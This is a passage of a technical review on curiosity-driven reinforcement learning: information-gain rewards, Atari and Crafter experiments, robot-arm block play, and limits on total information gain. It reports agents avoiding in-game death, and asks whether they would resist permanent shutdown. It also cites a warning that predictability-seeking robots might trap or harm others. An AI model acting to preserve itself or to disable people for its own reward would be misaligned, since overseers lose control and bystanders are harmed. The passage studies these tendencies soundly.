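An agent that plans with an incomplete model can overlook good experiments because the model is wrong about where they lead. OPAX, a method by Sukhija and colleagues, addresses this by planning optimistically. Its model estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The planner chooses the robot's actions and assumes that, within the predicted range, they will have the most informative outcome. For example, if the model predicts that a push will move a block 10 to 30 centimetres, and unexplored territory starts at 25, the planner assumes that the block will reach it. If the block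 stops at 15, the agent has still learned something about pushing.

The reward is the earlier bound on information gain, ½ ln(1 + model variance / noise variance), summed over everything the agent measures. Unlike plain disagreement, it accounts for the noise level.

Sukhija and colleagues prove that OPAX eventually removes all uncertainty about every situation the agent can reach within an episode. They assume that the model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty can be computed exactly, and that the real dynamics are sufficiently smooth. The bound on the remaining uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of episodes and grows with episode length to the power of 1.5. Planning over episodes twice as long therefore requires about eight times as many episodes for the same guarantee, at least in the worst case.

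The experiments show a smaller benefit from optimism. On simulated bodies such as a swimmer and a cheetah, OPAX did much better than random exploration. It also matched H-UCRL, which learns with a task reward, on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for, and did far better on new ones. But planners that maximised the same kind of reward without optimism were often about as good. When Sukhija and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, OPAX reduced its uncertainty about a pendulum only slightly faster than these planners. In a harder test with a robot arm and four blocks, it did about as well as the best competing methods over three runs.

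An agent can also plan with information as an exploration bonus. *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) describes a system that plans 20 steps ahead to maximize the task reward plus a weighted information term, takes the first step, and plans again. The weight determines how much task reward the robot gives up for information. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies latent disagreement to driving. The car first explores without a task reward to train its world model, then learns a driving task.

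### Recent work with and without planning

Reactive rewards are still used, even in systems with a world model. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to collect images for its own vision network. Their system, DySCOVER, rewards the arm for images that the network reconstructs badly and for movements whose results the world model failed to predict, but it never uses the world model to look ahead.

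Large, fast movements tend to produce large errors, so DySCOVER compares each error with the error it would expect in the same situation. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected error, with negative values set to zero. This removes most of the reward at a source of constant noise. But when the errors fluctuate, larger-than-expected errors still earn a reward, with no penalty for smaller ones, so the agent has a small incentive to stay.

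After 10 million steps, the vision network's error on a separate set of images was 14.5% lower than with a reward only for badly reconstructed images. Without the comparison to expected errors, the improvement was 6.8%. With random movement, the error was 25.9% higher than with the image reward. Zarifis and colleagues did not compare the system with one that plans for disagreement, so planning might have helped further.

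The planner in *OPINE-World* (2026) writes its world model as a computer program. It plays games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player has to discover the rules, and it chooses experiments using a Bayesian estimate of what the program still fails to explain. When the researchers removed this guidance, the agent got stuck in some games. In two of them, it kept repeating similar sequences of moves instead of testing interactions it did not yet understand. Occasional random moves did not make up for the missing guidance, and they often disrupted a plan when the agent already knew enough to win.

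The guidance did not help in every game. In some games, the agent used its moves to resolve uncertainties irrelevant to winning. *OPINE-World* notes that an agent often cannot know beforehand which uncertainties will matter.

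## What do agents do when curiosity is their only reward?

Plan2Explore gathered its experience without a task reward, but its designers judged it mainly by the tasks it could do afterwards. The broadest evidence of how agents behave while they explore is still the large-scale 2018 study by Burda and colleagues, who rewarded agents for prediction error.

### Fifty-four environments

The study covered 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two tasks in the robot simulator Roboschool, and the maze described earlier, with and without its television. The maze agents also received a reward for reaching the goal. In the other 52 environments, the agents learned without the game score or the signal that marks the end of a game.

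In most Atari games, the score rose during training even though curiosity was the agents' only reward, sometimes to a level comparable with that of agents trained on the score. Agents with inverse-dynamics features beat random play in 75% of the games. Random play is easy to beat, so this result shows that they learned something relevant to most of the games but is weak evidence that they played well.

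In Super Mario Bros., the agent got much further when Burda and colleagues ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel instead of 128. With 2,048 copies, it discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. They compared the two runs after equal numbers of training updates, so the agent had also played far more of the game in the larger run. They conclude that a purely curious agent improves as the underlying learning algorithm gets better, but they don't claim that it learns from less experience.

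Of the two Roboschool agents, one moved a paddle in a game with two balls and learned to intercept and hit them when they came into its area. The other controlled Ant, a simulated robot with eight joints, and developed a movement that resembled walking. Ant's usual reward is based on progress along a track, which is a poor measure of exploration because a curious Ant may go in any direction.

In two-player Pong, an agent rewarded only for curiosity controlled both paddles. The rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. It began to cycle through random background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions. The two sides shared the first layers of one network, and the researchers treated their moves as a single combined action, so the long rallies don't show two separate players learning to cooperate. The changing colours appeared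 only after the game had stopped working properly, and there is no sign that the agent was seeking them.

### What an agent loses by dying

Reinforcement learning normally stops counting rewards when a game ends. A squared prediction error is never negative, so under this rule a curious agent can only gain by staying alive, even if it has almost nothing left to learn. If the rewards were negative, it would do best to end the game as quickly as possible. Either way, the end signal would affect how long the agent survives, independently of curiosity.

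Burda and colleagues therefore let the return continue across restarts, so whether the agent avoids death depends on what comes next.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a new area yields a constant reward of 0.1 per step and the familiar opening scene a constant 0.02, with γ = 0.99. Staying in the new area gives a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If the agent dies and needs 60 steps to get back, its return is about 6.4, of which 0.9 comes from the journey and 5.5 from the new area afterwards. Dying therefore reduces its return by about 3.6.

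Once the new area has become as familiar as the opening, living and dying are both worth 2, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. With an end signal, dying would be worth 0, so the agent would still have a reason to stay alive.

The agents did avoid dying, as this reasoning predicts, but that is only weak evidence for the fourth mark of agent behaviour, protecting the ability to continue. Surviving helped them reach more surprises, but when they died they lost only their place in the game, because another game always followed. The experiment therefore cannot show whether they would have avoided a permanent shutdown.

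### Side effects and means

Breakout may be a case of a lasting change. The player bounces a ball off a paddle into a wall of bricks, and each brick it hits disappears. Burda and colleagues argue that the remaining bricks form more and more complicated patterns, which gives the agent more to be curious about. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the original wall, which the agent can predict well.

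One explanation is that the agent clears bricks because doing so leads to later surprises. But each collision may also be hard to predict, so an agent that pursued only immediate surprise would clear the same bricks. The game score alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but one could test them by making every brick reappear a second after the ball hits it. Collisions would stay mostly as surprising, but clearing bricks would no longer lead to later surprises. If the agent then hit fewer bricks, the later surprises must have mattered.

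The other behaviours are ambiguous in the same way. A rally shows persistence, but if every return of the ball brings some reward, the agent never has to persist without reward. Mario moves through new scenery on the way to a new level, so the agent can progress without giving up a reward now for a larger one later. These agents clearly learned to control paddles, a walking body and a game character, but it is less clear that they planned far ahead.

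### Who put the surprises there?

In some games, including Atlantis and IceHockey, a curious agent did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score may have little to do with exploration, or that the agent may explore badly. A low score alone does not show which explanation is correct.

They also suggest that the successes owe a lot to game designers, who arrange challenges in an order that guides players. Failing in Mario returns a player to the start of the level, which they have already seen, so they see new things by succeeding. Seeking novelty therefore leads to much the same behaviour as playing well. If this explanation is right, curious agents should have more trouble where progress takes many steps that bring nothing new.

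*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft that helps to test what agents do when curiosity is their only reward. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world of 64 × 64 cells, where the player has to find food and water, sleep somewhere safe and defend itself against monsters. It can also collect materials, make tools and place objects. The player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, and it needs wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace to make that pickaxe. Building the furnace requires stone, which the player can mine only with a wooden pickaxe.

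Hafner measured how often agents unlocked each of 22 achievements during a million steps of training. The overall score is a geometric mean of the success rates, with an adjustment that prevents a single zero from wiping out the score. An agent that unlocked five achievements in half of its episodes and none of the others would score 1.4%. The game's own reward is 1 for each achievement unlocked in an episode, with small adjustments for gaining or losing health:

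| Player | Crafter score | Average return per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2, trained on the game's reward | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| PPO, trained on the game's reward | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| Plan2Explore, without the game's reward | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| Random network distillation, without the game's reward | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| Random actions | 1.6% | 2.1 |

The two curious agents scored only slightly higher than an agent acting at random, and neither earned a higher return. The environment tests self-protection more than most Atari games do, because a player who does nothing eventually dies of hunger, thirst or exhaustion. Eating, drinking and waking up safely count as achievements, so an agent that had reliably learned to look after itself would probably have scored higher.

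Hafner saw agents trained on the game's reward build tunnels, bridges and houses and grow plantations. A house or a plantation remains useful long after the agent has made it, so these are much better examples of lasting change than the missing bricks in Breakout. But they are no evidence that curiosity alone produces such behaviour.

### People and agents in the same game

It is hard to say whether the curious agents failed because of what their rewards favoured or because they learned badly. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, provide some evidence on both. They let adults and children play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without showing them a score or telling them the goal. They also trained 13 agents on each of three rewards for a million steps. One reward favoured visiting a wide variety of states, another was NovelD,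 and the third was a task reward based on the game's achievements.

Adults did better than the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five measures of exploration, including the share of the map visited and the number of achievements unlocked. But adults already know what tools such as pickaxes are for, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their motives. The agents with the task reward lacked this knowledge and still beat the agents with intrinsic rewards on most measures.

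The most puzzling result came from the agents rewarded for variety. Lidayan and colleagues measured the variety of visited states as entropy, and these agents had less of it than the other trained agents. The measure used a simplified description of the game, so it was not identical to the reward. Even so, the result suggests that some of the failure came from a poorly chosen reward formula or from poor learning, since a weak learner may never discover the behaviour its objective favours.

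Lidayan and colleagues also found that human players who unlocked more achievements tended to have higher entropy and higher *empowerment*, which is how much their actions could influence what happened next. Information gain was not consistently related to success. In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers suggest that variety is a useful guide early in exploration and that control is a better one later.

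This does not show that people explore to gain control. The researchers added up empowerment over all states and treated actions a player had not tried as giving little influence, so a player who tries more things in more places will tend to get a higher total, whatever their motive. The measure of information gain was also crude. It depended on how many times a player had tried an action in a given state, so even actions that had no effect counted as informative. A more direct measure of what players had learned might produce a different result.

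### A robot arm with four blocks

Lasting changes should be easier to recognise when objects stay where the agent leaves them. In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022), Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius gave a simulated robot arm four blocks on a large flat surface and no task. Their system, CEE-US, used the disagreement among five world models as its reward. It planned 30 steps ahead, took the first action, then planned again.

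Each model was a *graph neural network*, which represents every object separately and learns how objects affect one another. The researchers trained the models after each round of 2,000 steps. The arm was repeatedly moving a block after eight rounds (about 11 minutes of interaction), lifting blocks after about 30 (40 minutes), and frequently throwing and flipping them after 50 (67 minutes), based on Sancaktar and colleagues' figure of 45 rounds per hour. Agents that learned a policy from prediction error, random network distillation or one-step disagreement rarely touched the blocks even after 300 rounds.

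The reward did not refer to objects, but the designers had built objects into the structure of the graph networks, which made the arm more likely to play with blocks. In a simpler environment, ordinary neural networks with the same planner needed about ten times as much experience to produce similar amounts of object play. Early in training, the ordinary networks' uncertainty was high near the walls, while the graph networks' uncertainty was already concentrated around the objects.

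The arm also stacked blocks, but only after the curiosity phase, when the researchers rewarded the planner for building a tower. By then, the models had already learned how blocks move from the curiosity phase.

*Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (Sancaktar, Piater and Martius, 2023) explains why a robot arm rewarded only for curiosity tends not to build towers. With imperfect models and short plans, an agent that seeks disagreement among its models' predictions prefers chaotic events such as throwing and flipping objects, in which small differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. Careful stacking produces less disagreement.

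They therefore added a reward for regular arrangements. In one version, the system records how far apart each pair of blocks is in each horizontal direction, and the reward is the negative entropy of these records. Three scattered blocks may have three different spacings, for a reward of −ln 3, or about −1.10. In an evenly spaced line, two of the three spacings match, which raises the reward to −0.64. In a tower, all horizontal spacings are zero, so the reward is 0, the maximum.

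With this reward added to disagreement, the arm built towers and other regular structures during free play with six blocks. The models it trained were also better for construction tasks later:

| Later task | Disagreement only | Disagreement and regularity |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of three blocks | 40% | 75% |
| Pyramid of five blocks | 14% | 49% |
| Throwing four blocks | 49% | 32% |

A reward for regularity is intrinsic, since the system can calculate it from what it observes, but the agent earns it for a tidy arrangement whether or not it learns anything. The towers are therefore not evidence of what an agent rewarded only for gaining knowledge would do.

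When regularity was the only reward, the arm sometimes arranged the blocks in a line and then avoided touching them for the rest of the episode. According to Sancaktar and colleagues, the planner left the line alone because it found nothing better within its short horizon. This is a simpler explanation than that the robot was protecting its work. A stronger test would be to knock one block out of place and see whether the arm repaired the line or tried to prevent another disturbance.

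When disagreement was the only reward, the displaced blocks look like side effects of pushes and throws that were rewarding in themselves. Neither study shows the arm putting a block somewhere in order to use it later, and episodes of 100 steps left little time to benefit from doing so. The arm could also throw blocks out of reach, which would prevent it from learning more from them during that episode. An agent that protected its access to future learning would try to avoid this, so counting how often blocks ended up out of reach would be a useful test, especially if the researchers compared short planning horizons with long ones.

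### Telling the agent what is interesting

Later work has tried to make exploration more purposeful by adding human ideas about what is interesting. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) note that rewards such as information gain often lead only to low-level interactions. They give the example of a robot that could learn by hitting a desk at many different speeds, while a person would probably open the drawer.

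One system shows GPT-4 pairs of images and asks which is more interesting. It turns the answers into a reward and adds a second reward for ensemble disagreement. In a dull situation, the agent mostly looks for something more interesting. Once the agent finds it, the system gives disagreement more weight, and the agent tries new actions there. For example, it might first go to a key and then pick it up.

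Sancaktar and colleagues report that agents interacted more with objects in a dungeon game and at a simulated desk when GPT-4 helped guide their curiosity. This play may look more like pursuing a goal, because a key or a drawer can be useful for a later task. But GPT-4's training data reflect what people care about, so part of the guidance came from human preferences. We can't conclude from this system that curiosity would have discovered those preferences by itself.

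A test by Zarifis and colleagues comes closer to pure curiosity. Their simulated arm had first explored an empty scene, where all visible change came from its own movements. The researchers then added objects and continued training for a million steps. They compared DySCOVER, which rewards errors in both reconstructing images and predicting the results of movements, with an agent that received only the reward for images:

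| Average per training cycle | Image reward only | DySCOVER |
|---|---|---|
| Object movements of more than 5 cm | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Largest object displacement | 12.2 cm | 17.9 cm |

The prediction reward often rose while an object was moving, so the arm could earn it immediately by pushing things around. Moving objects farther clearly changes the surroundings, but these measurements don't show that the arm chose where the objects ended up. The wider range of movements helped the vision network, whose error on the objects was 17% lower than with the image reward alone, but this benefit doesn't require the arm to have planned the objects' final positions.

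### Making the world easier to predict

A reward can depend entirely on an agent's beliefs and still favour a world with fewer surprises. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared several rewards of this kind in an environment with two rooms, one empty and the other containing moving particles. The agent sees only a small area around itself, but it can permanently stop a particle within view by "tagging" it.

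Suppose a particle jumps at random between four squares while the agent watches. The agent learns which square the particle is on each time it looks, so a reward for information about the present state is 2 bits per look. The agent loses this reward if it tags the particle. While the particle is visible, a reward for certainty gives the agent no reason to tag it, because the agent always knows where it is.

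Rhinehart and colleagues wanted a reward that also counts how much the world changes over time. If a particle spends equal time on each of four squares, the entropy of its positions is 2 bits, even if the agent was always certain where it was. Once the agent tags the particle, it stays on one square, and the entropy falls towards zero over time.

The IC2 method calculates a belief about the current state and the average of its beliefs over the episode. The reward is minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. In the example, a belief that the particle is on one square differs from an average spread evenly over four squares by 2 bits, so the reward is −2. As the stopped particle's square gains weight in the average, the penalty shrinks towards zero.

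The agent's world model first has to include the particles. Otherwise it might represent the world as an empty room with nothing to control. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate exploration policy to collect data for the world model, rewarding it for disagreement among an ensemble of models. A second policy learned to make the modelled world more predictable.

They tested the rewards in small and large versions of the two rooms and in a Doom environment, where a player who cannot move turns around and shoots approaching monsters. Each result comes from three training runs with 50 test episodes each:

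| Reward | Particles stopped, small version | Particles stopped, large version | Monsters killed in Doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 28.2 |
| Certainty about the present state | 6% | 0% | 7.2 |
| Information gained about the present state | 0% | 26% | 0.2 |
| Random actions | 61% | 27% | 14.2 |

Random actions stopped many particles because tagging was one of only six available actions. IC2 still did much better, coming close to the 98% achieved by a scripted policy with access to the full state of the small environment. In Doom, IC2 killed about as many monsters as an agent that was trained on the task reward and had access to hidden information.

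The comparison also shows that rewarding an agent for reducing uncertainty about the present state is not enough to make it control its environment. The agent rewarded for certainty stopped very few particles. The agent rewarded for information usually watched moving objects without interfering. In Doom, it kept a nearby monster in view because the monster's random movements were hard to predict, much as a surprisal-seeking agent keeps watching a noisy television.

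Tagging particles is the clearest case here of an agent changing its surroundings as a means to an end. IC2 gives no bonus for pressing the tag button, and the benefit comes afterwards, when the particle stays still. In the small version, the agent tagged particles more often than random actions did when stopping them increased its reward, and the information-seeking agent stopped none when doing so would have removed its source of reward. However, stopping particles makes the future easier to predict and leaves less to learn from them. Tagging meets the third mark of agent behaviour only if the test counts usefulness for whatever objective the agent actually has.

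The effect also depends on the exact reward. Rhinehart and colleagues combined a reward for staying in familiar states with one for information about the present state. This agent stopped 92% of the particles in the small environment but killed no monsters in Doom. It kept them in view instead, perhaps because the information reward outweighed the other one.

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that robots with similar rewards might trap or disable one another to make their surroundings more predictable. Such a robot might also learn to trap or destroy nearby living things, unless it estimated that cooperation would reduce future uncertainty more. These are predictions about possible deployments, but in the experiments, the agents did stop particles, trap a bouncing box and shoot simulated monsters without any task reward.

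## Does the drive to learn run out?

Researchers usually stop training a curious agent after a fixed number of steps, often while it still has plenty to learn. We therefore rely mostly on theory to predict how the agent would behave once little is left to learn. When the reward is information gain about something that never changes, the theory starts from the fact that an agent cannot, on average, gain more information than it lacks at the start.

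### The limit on total gain

Suppose a charger is in one of eight rooms, and the maze robot assigns each a probability of 1/8. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It opens the rooms one at a time until only one possible location remains.

Opening the first room gains an expected 0.54 bits. If that room is empty, opening the second gains an expected 0.59 bits, because only seven candidates remain. But one time in eight the robot finds the charger in the first room and never opens the second, so the second look adds only 0.59 × 7/8, or 0.52 bits, to the expected total. By the same calculation, the next five looks add 0.49, 0.45, 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25 bits. The seven looks add up to exactly 3 bits. The robot never has to open the eighth room, because if the other seven are empty, the charger must be there.

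A robot that could ask which half of the remaining rooms holds the charger would gain 1 bit from each of three questions. It would finish sooner, but its total would also be 3 bits.

Both cases follow from the chain rule for mutual information. If θ is the unknown and the agent makes three observations, then

I(θ; o₁, o₂, o₃) = I(θ; o₁) + I(θ; o₂ | o₁) + I(θ; o₃ | o₁, o₂)

Each term on the right is the expected gain from one observation, given the earlier ones. The left side equals the initial entropy of θ minus the entropy the agent expects to remain. If θ has countably many possible values, entropy cannot fall below zero, so the expected gains cannot add up to more than the initial entropy. Sun and colleagues proved the addition rule for information gain, which holds however the agent chooses its actions.

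The limit applies to averages, and a single run can exceed it. If the robot gives a room only a 10% chance of holding the charger, its initial entropy is 0.47 bits, but finding the charger there yields log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. So if an agent's initial beliefs are badly wrong, an outside observer who knows the truth can expect it to collect more than its initial entropy. The total is still finite if the agent initially gave the truth a nonzero probability w. Because gains are never negative, the expected total in the true world is at most the initial entropy divided by w, which is 4.7 bits here.

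Several theorems about idealised agents use this limit to show that exploration fades. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that its agent's probability of exploring, which depends on the expected information gain, goes to zero. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), the agent explores by handing an episode over to a human mentor, with a probability p of at most η times the expected gain, where η is a constant. The expected gain from a handover is then at least p/η, and because handovers happen with probability p, each episode adds at least p²/η to the expected total. Apart from a constant that depends on the prior, the sum of p² over all episodes is therefore at most η times the initial entropy. With η = 0.1 and an entropy of 10 nats, that sum is at most 1, so the agent can expect no more than 100 episodes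 in which p is 10% or higher.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) applies the same argument to another agent with a mentor. The agent starts with finite entropy, so it can't gain infinite information. All of these agents have something else to do when they are not exploring.

### When the unknown is a number

A coin's bias can be any number from 0 to 1, so there is no finite entropy to cap the total. For a coin of completely unknown bias, the expected gains in nats are:

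| Tosses so far | Expected total gain so far | Expected gain from the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 3.04 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 4.19 | 0.00005 |

The total keeps growing, but each tenfold increase in tosses adds only about 1.15 nats, because the error in the estimated bias shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tosses. Finding one more decimal place of the bias adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and takes 100 times as many tosses.

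Sun and colleagues use this coin to show that an infinite horizon can make the value of curiosity infinite. They therefore discount later gains, and interpret the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the agent will have to leave the environment after each step.

Models with more unknowns follow the same pattern. According to *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, the useful information in N observations grows roughly as (K/2) ln N for a model with K adjustable numbers, so the next observation adds about K/(2N). If this formula applied to a model with a million adjustable numbers, an observation would still add 0.005 nats after 100 million observations, as much as a coin toss adds after 100 tosses. In a complicated world, the information gained from each observation can therefore take a very long time to become small.

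*Predictability, complexity and learning* plots the expected gain against the number of observations, N, as a *learning curve*. The area under the curve is the total information gained. The curve falls to zero as observations accumulate, but it can fall more slowly than 1/N. *Information theory and learning* describes processes too rich to capture with any fixed number of parameters, where the total grows as a power of N, and reports hints that language may be one of them. If the total grew as √N, the gain per observation after 10,000 observations would be 0.005, a hundred times the gain for the coin.

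Sukhija and colleagues prove a more general form of diminishing gains for agents that explore in repeated episodes. The expected gain from episode N is no larger than the average gain over all episodes so far. If an agent has gained 5 nats in 100 episodes, the hundredth added at most 0.05 nats on average. This holds because the agent could have run the same experiment earlier, when it knew less and would have learned at least as much from it.

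This reasoning assumes that every experiment is available from the start. In a single long life, gains can rise again when a door opens onto an unexplored part of the maze. Sun and colleagues give an extreme example, a growing supply of slot machines. Machine n has n possible outcomes, and the first pull is worth roughly ln n nats. If new machines become available fast enough, the value of the best first pull grows so quickly that even the discounted total is infinite. They conclude that the environment's information content, or its growth rate, must be bounded for the agent's value to make sense.

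A large supply of unknowns can also keep an agent learning things that are of no use to it. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* analyses an agent that earns a task reward but is also curious about which observations belong to each of its internal categories. One action leads to many distinct observations but has a lower task reward. If the world has at least 2K + 2 states, the agent keeps learning new facts over all K episodes, but they don't help with its task. Its losses from preferring this action grow in proportion to K.

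### Small rewards and no competition

A falling reward does not have to change behaviour. An agent that maximises its return chooses by comparing actions, and multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change how the actions rank. After 10,000 tosses, another toss of the coin is worth only 0.00005 nats, but an ideal maximiser will keep tossing if nothing else offers any information.

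*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a related point about knowledge-seeking agents, idealised agents whose only aim is to learn which environment they are in. They can focus on exploring because they don't have to balance it against exploiting what they know. When observations are noisy, the information left to gain usually never reaches exactly zero, so the agent never has a reason to stop exploring.

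A small penalty for each toss changes this. If the designer set an energy penalty of 0.001 nats per toss, tossing would stop being worthwhile after about 500 tosses, because 1/(2 × 500) = 0.001. A task reward has a similar effect. As explained earlier, a fixed bonus for information can fade too fast to correct mistaken estimates of a task reward. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* fixes this by taking the square root of the gain and multiplying it by a factor that reflects how much task reward is at stake. Ignoring that factor, a gain of about 0.0001 after 10,000 visits becomes a bonus of 0.01, and the bonus shrinks at the same rate as the error it has to cover.

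Trained agents are also less exact than ideal ones. Many policies choose actions at random, with better actions more likely. If the odds of choosing one action over another are e raised to the difference between their values, an agent picks the better of two actions 50.001% of the time when their values differ by 0.00005. Noise in training can easily hide a difference that small. A trained agent may therefore gradually stop experimenting long before an ideal agent with the same reward would.

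Rescaling can keep the bonus from fading as the agent learns. In a small demonstration, Houthooft and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network on a simple curve, then added data from outside the range it had seen. The information gain jumped, then declined as the network fit the new data. But VIME divides each gain by a median of recent gains, so its typical bonus does not shrink as the gains do.

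Belikov describes the same effect for novelty rewards that the system rescales within each batch of episodes. As the episodes become more alike, rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain, so some episodes still earn more reward than others even as the agent explores less. A steady bonus after long training therefore doesn't show that the agent is still learning much, since the designer's scaling can produce it.

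### New information from the same die

The limit on total gain assumes that the unknown stays the same. A die's odds are fixed, but each throw produces a new unknown face. In Belikov's example from earlier, seeing the face of a fair die is worth ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, and the agent gains that much on every throw. If the agent doesn't know the odds at first, it also gains information about them, but this gain soon shrinks. Six faces have five independent probabilities, so after N throws the gain is about 5/(2N) nats per throw. Over 1,000 throws of a die that turns out to be fair, an agent with no initial preference among possible odds gains about 12 nats of information about the odds and 1,792 nats about the faces.

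The chain rule holds in both cases. Each new throw adds 1.79 nats of uncertainty, so the limit on total reward rises as fast as the agent collects reward.

Belikov calls this behaviour "camping on a toy". He also uses the phrase for agents rewarded for empowerment, which may keep flipping a switch with many settings because the switch responds immediately and predictably. In one example of camping from training, Doom agents that Rhinehart and colleagues rewarded for information about the present state kept monsters in view.

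Belikov thinks the problem affects all information-based rewards and that the agent probably can't solve it alone. The first claim is too broad if it includes rewards for learning fixed rules. A robot rewarded only for learning a die's odds will leave the die once it can learn more elsewhere.

He proposes changing the environment instead. Each action would use energy, and an agent low on energy would move more weakly and less predictably until it found food. In one version, the amount of random motor noise is −ln(e/e_max), up to a maximum, where e is the current energy and e_max is the full charge. The noise is 0 at full charge, 0.69 at half charge and 2.3 at a tenth. An agent rewarded for empowerment would then have a reason to leave its switch and recharge, because noisy movements give it less control.

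The remedy is less convincing for an agent that only watches a die. Motor noise does not make the faces harder to see, so it matters only if the agent has to throw the die or hold its camera steady. Even if hunger drives the agent away, it can return as soon as it has eaten. Belikov suggests the environment as a future experiment, so it is not yet known how trained agents would respond.

### An alarm and a display

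The alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues, described earlier, gives agents with different rewards the same choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. The choice is permanent because inspecting leaves the display off for good, and an agent that plays never gets another chance to inspect. The agent can hear the alarm either way. If it plays, it picks the display's digit by pressing one of two buttons, but the colour is random.

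The prior gives a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first alarm check, 1/8 at the second, and so on. The entropy of this prior is 2 bits, so no agent can expect to gain more than that. From the prior, one can work out the expected total gain at each stage:

| Stage | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| After the first action | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| After 1 alarm check | 1.50 bits | 0.81 bits |
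| After 2 alarm checks | 1.75 bits | 1.30 bits |
| After 3 alarm checks | 1.88 bits | 1.59 bits |
| After 4 alarm checks | 1.94 bits | 1.77 bits |
| In the limit | 2 bits | 2 bits |

An agent that inspects is ahead at every finite stage, so it also has the higher total under any discount factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, inspecting is worth 1.68 bits and playing is worth 1.27. But if the agent adds up its gains over an infinite future without discounting, inspecting, playing and any random mixture of the two are all worth exactly 2 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer inspecting.

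Other rewards, such as surprisal, give the agent a reason to play rather than inspect. The random colour adds 1 bit of surprisal each time the display is active, even though the agent already knows the odds. With γ = 0.9, playing yields a total of 8.0 bits of surprisal, compared with 2.7 for inspecting. A more patient agent also chooses to play.

An agent rewarded for empowerment also plays. While the display is on, pressing a button changes the digit, which gives the agent 1 bit of influence. An agent that inspects instead has no influence on what it sees after the first action. Playing yields an average of half a bit per step over display and alarm steps, and this continues forever.

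A count-based bonus is low after an inspection because almost every observation is the same. Viteri and colleagues prove that, over 1,000 steps, the bonus totals at most 65 for inspecting and at least 85 for pressing the same button throughout. Over an infinite future, neither the total nor the average per step distinguishes the two choices, because for both the total grows without limit and the average goes to zero.

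*AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrated the attraction to surprisal by placing simulated knowledge-seeking agents in a grid world with a tile that produced random observations. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the tile. A third, rewarded for information gain, ignored it. The environment was designed to trap the first two agents, so the demonstration shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

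### How bad is it to skip the inspection?

The two agents tie at 2 bits, even though one knows the answer and the other has to guess, because information gain measures average uncertainty. After ten silent alarm checks, the playing agent gives a probability of only 1 in 1,025 that the alarm will still ring, so averaged over the prior, almost nothing is left to learn.

Now suppose the alarm is set to ring at the thousandth check. After ten silent checks, the playing agent is 99.9% confident of the wrong answer. It will eventually hear this alarm, but the alarm could always have been set to ring later. Viteri and colleagues judge exploration by the worst case, and in the worst case the playing agent's guess therefore never becomes better than a coin toss.

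A Bayesian could reply that such late alarms are extremely improbable, so the playing agent has lost very little. This objection is fair if the agent trusts its prior, but weaker if the prior was chosen mainly for convenience or if a late alarm would be a disaster. The surprisal and empowerment results do not depend on this dispute in the same way, because agents with those rewards skip the inspection even though it would give them better information at every finite stage.

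### Four bits at once or three in stages

As mentioned earlier, two of the paper's four rewards for changes in beliefs can favour learning less. In the example that shows this, a world has four hidden bits, which makes 16 equally likely possibilities. At the start, the agent chooses between seeing all four bits immediately and seeing three of them one after another. In the second case, it never sees the fourth. The totals are:

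| Reward for each change in beliefs | All four at once | Three in stages, γ = 0.9 | Three in stages, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4.00 | 2.71 | 3.00 |
| Brier reward | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger reward | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.76 |
| Absolute reward | 1.88 | 2.71 | 3.00 |

The absolute reward adds up how far each probability moves. When the agent learns one bit, eight possibilities rise from 1/16 to 1/8 and the other eight fall to zero, for a total movement of 1. The second and third bits each add another 1. If the agent instead learns all four bits at once, one possibility rises by 15/16 and the others fall by a total of 15/16, for a movement of 1.88. A single update can never yield more than 2, however much it reveals, so the agent earns more by learning three bits one at a time than by learning all four at once.

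The Hellinger reward, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, has the same defect. An agent with either reward has a reason to stretch out its learning, which would make its reward last longer.

### Where total information is a reliable guide

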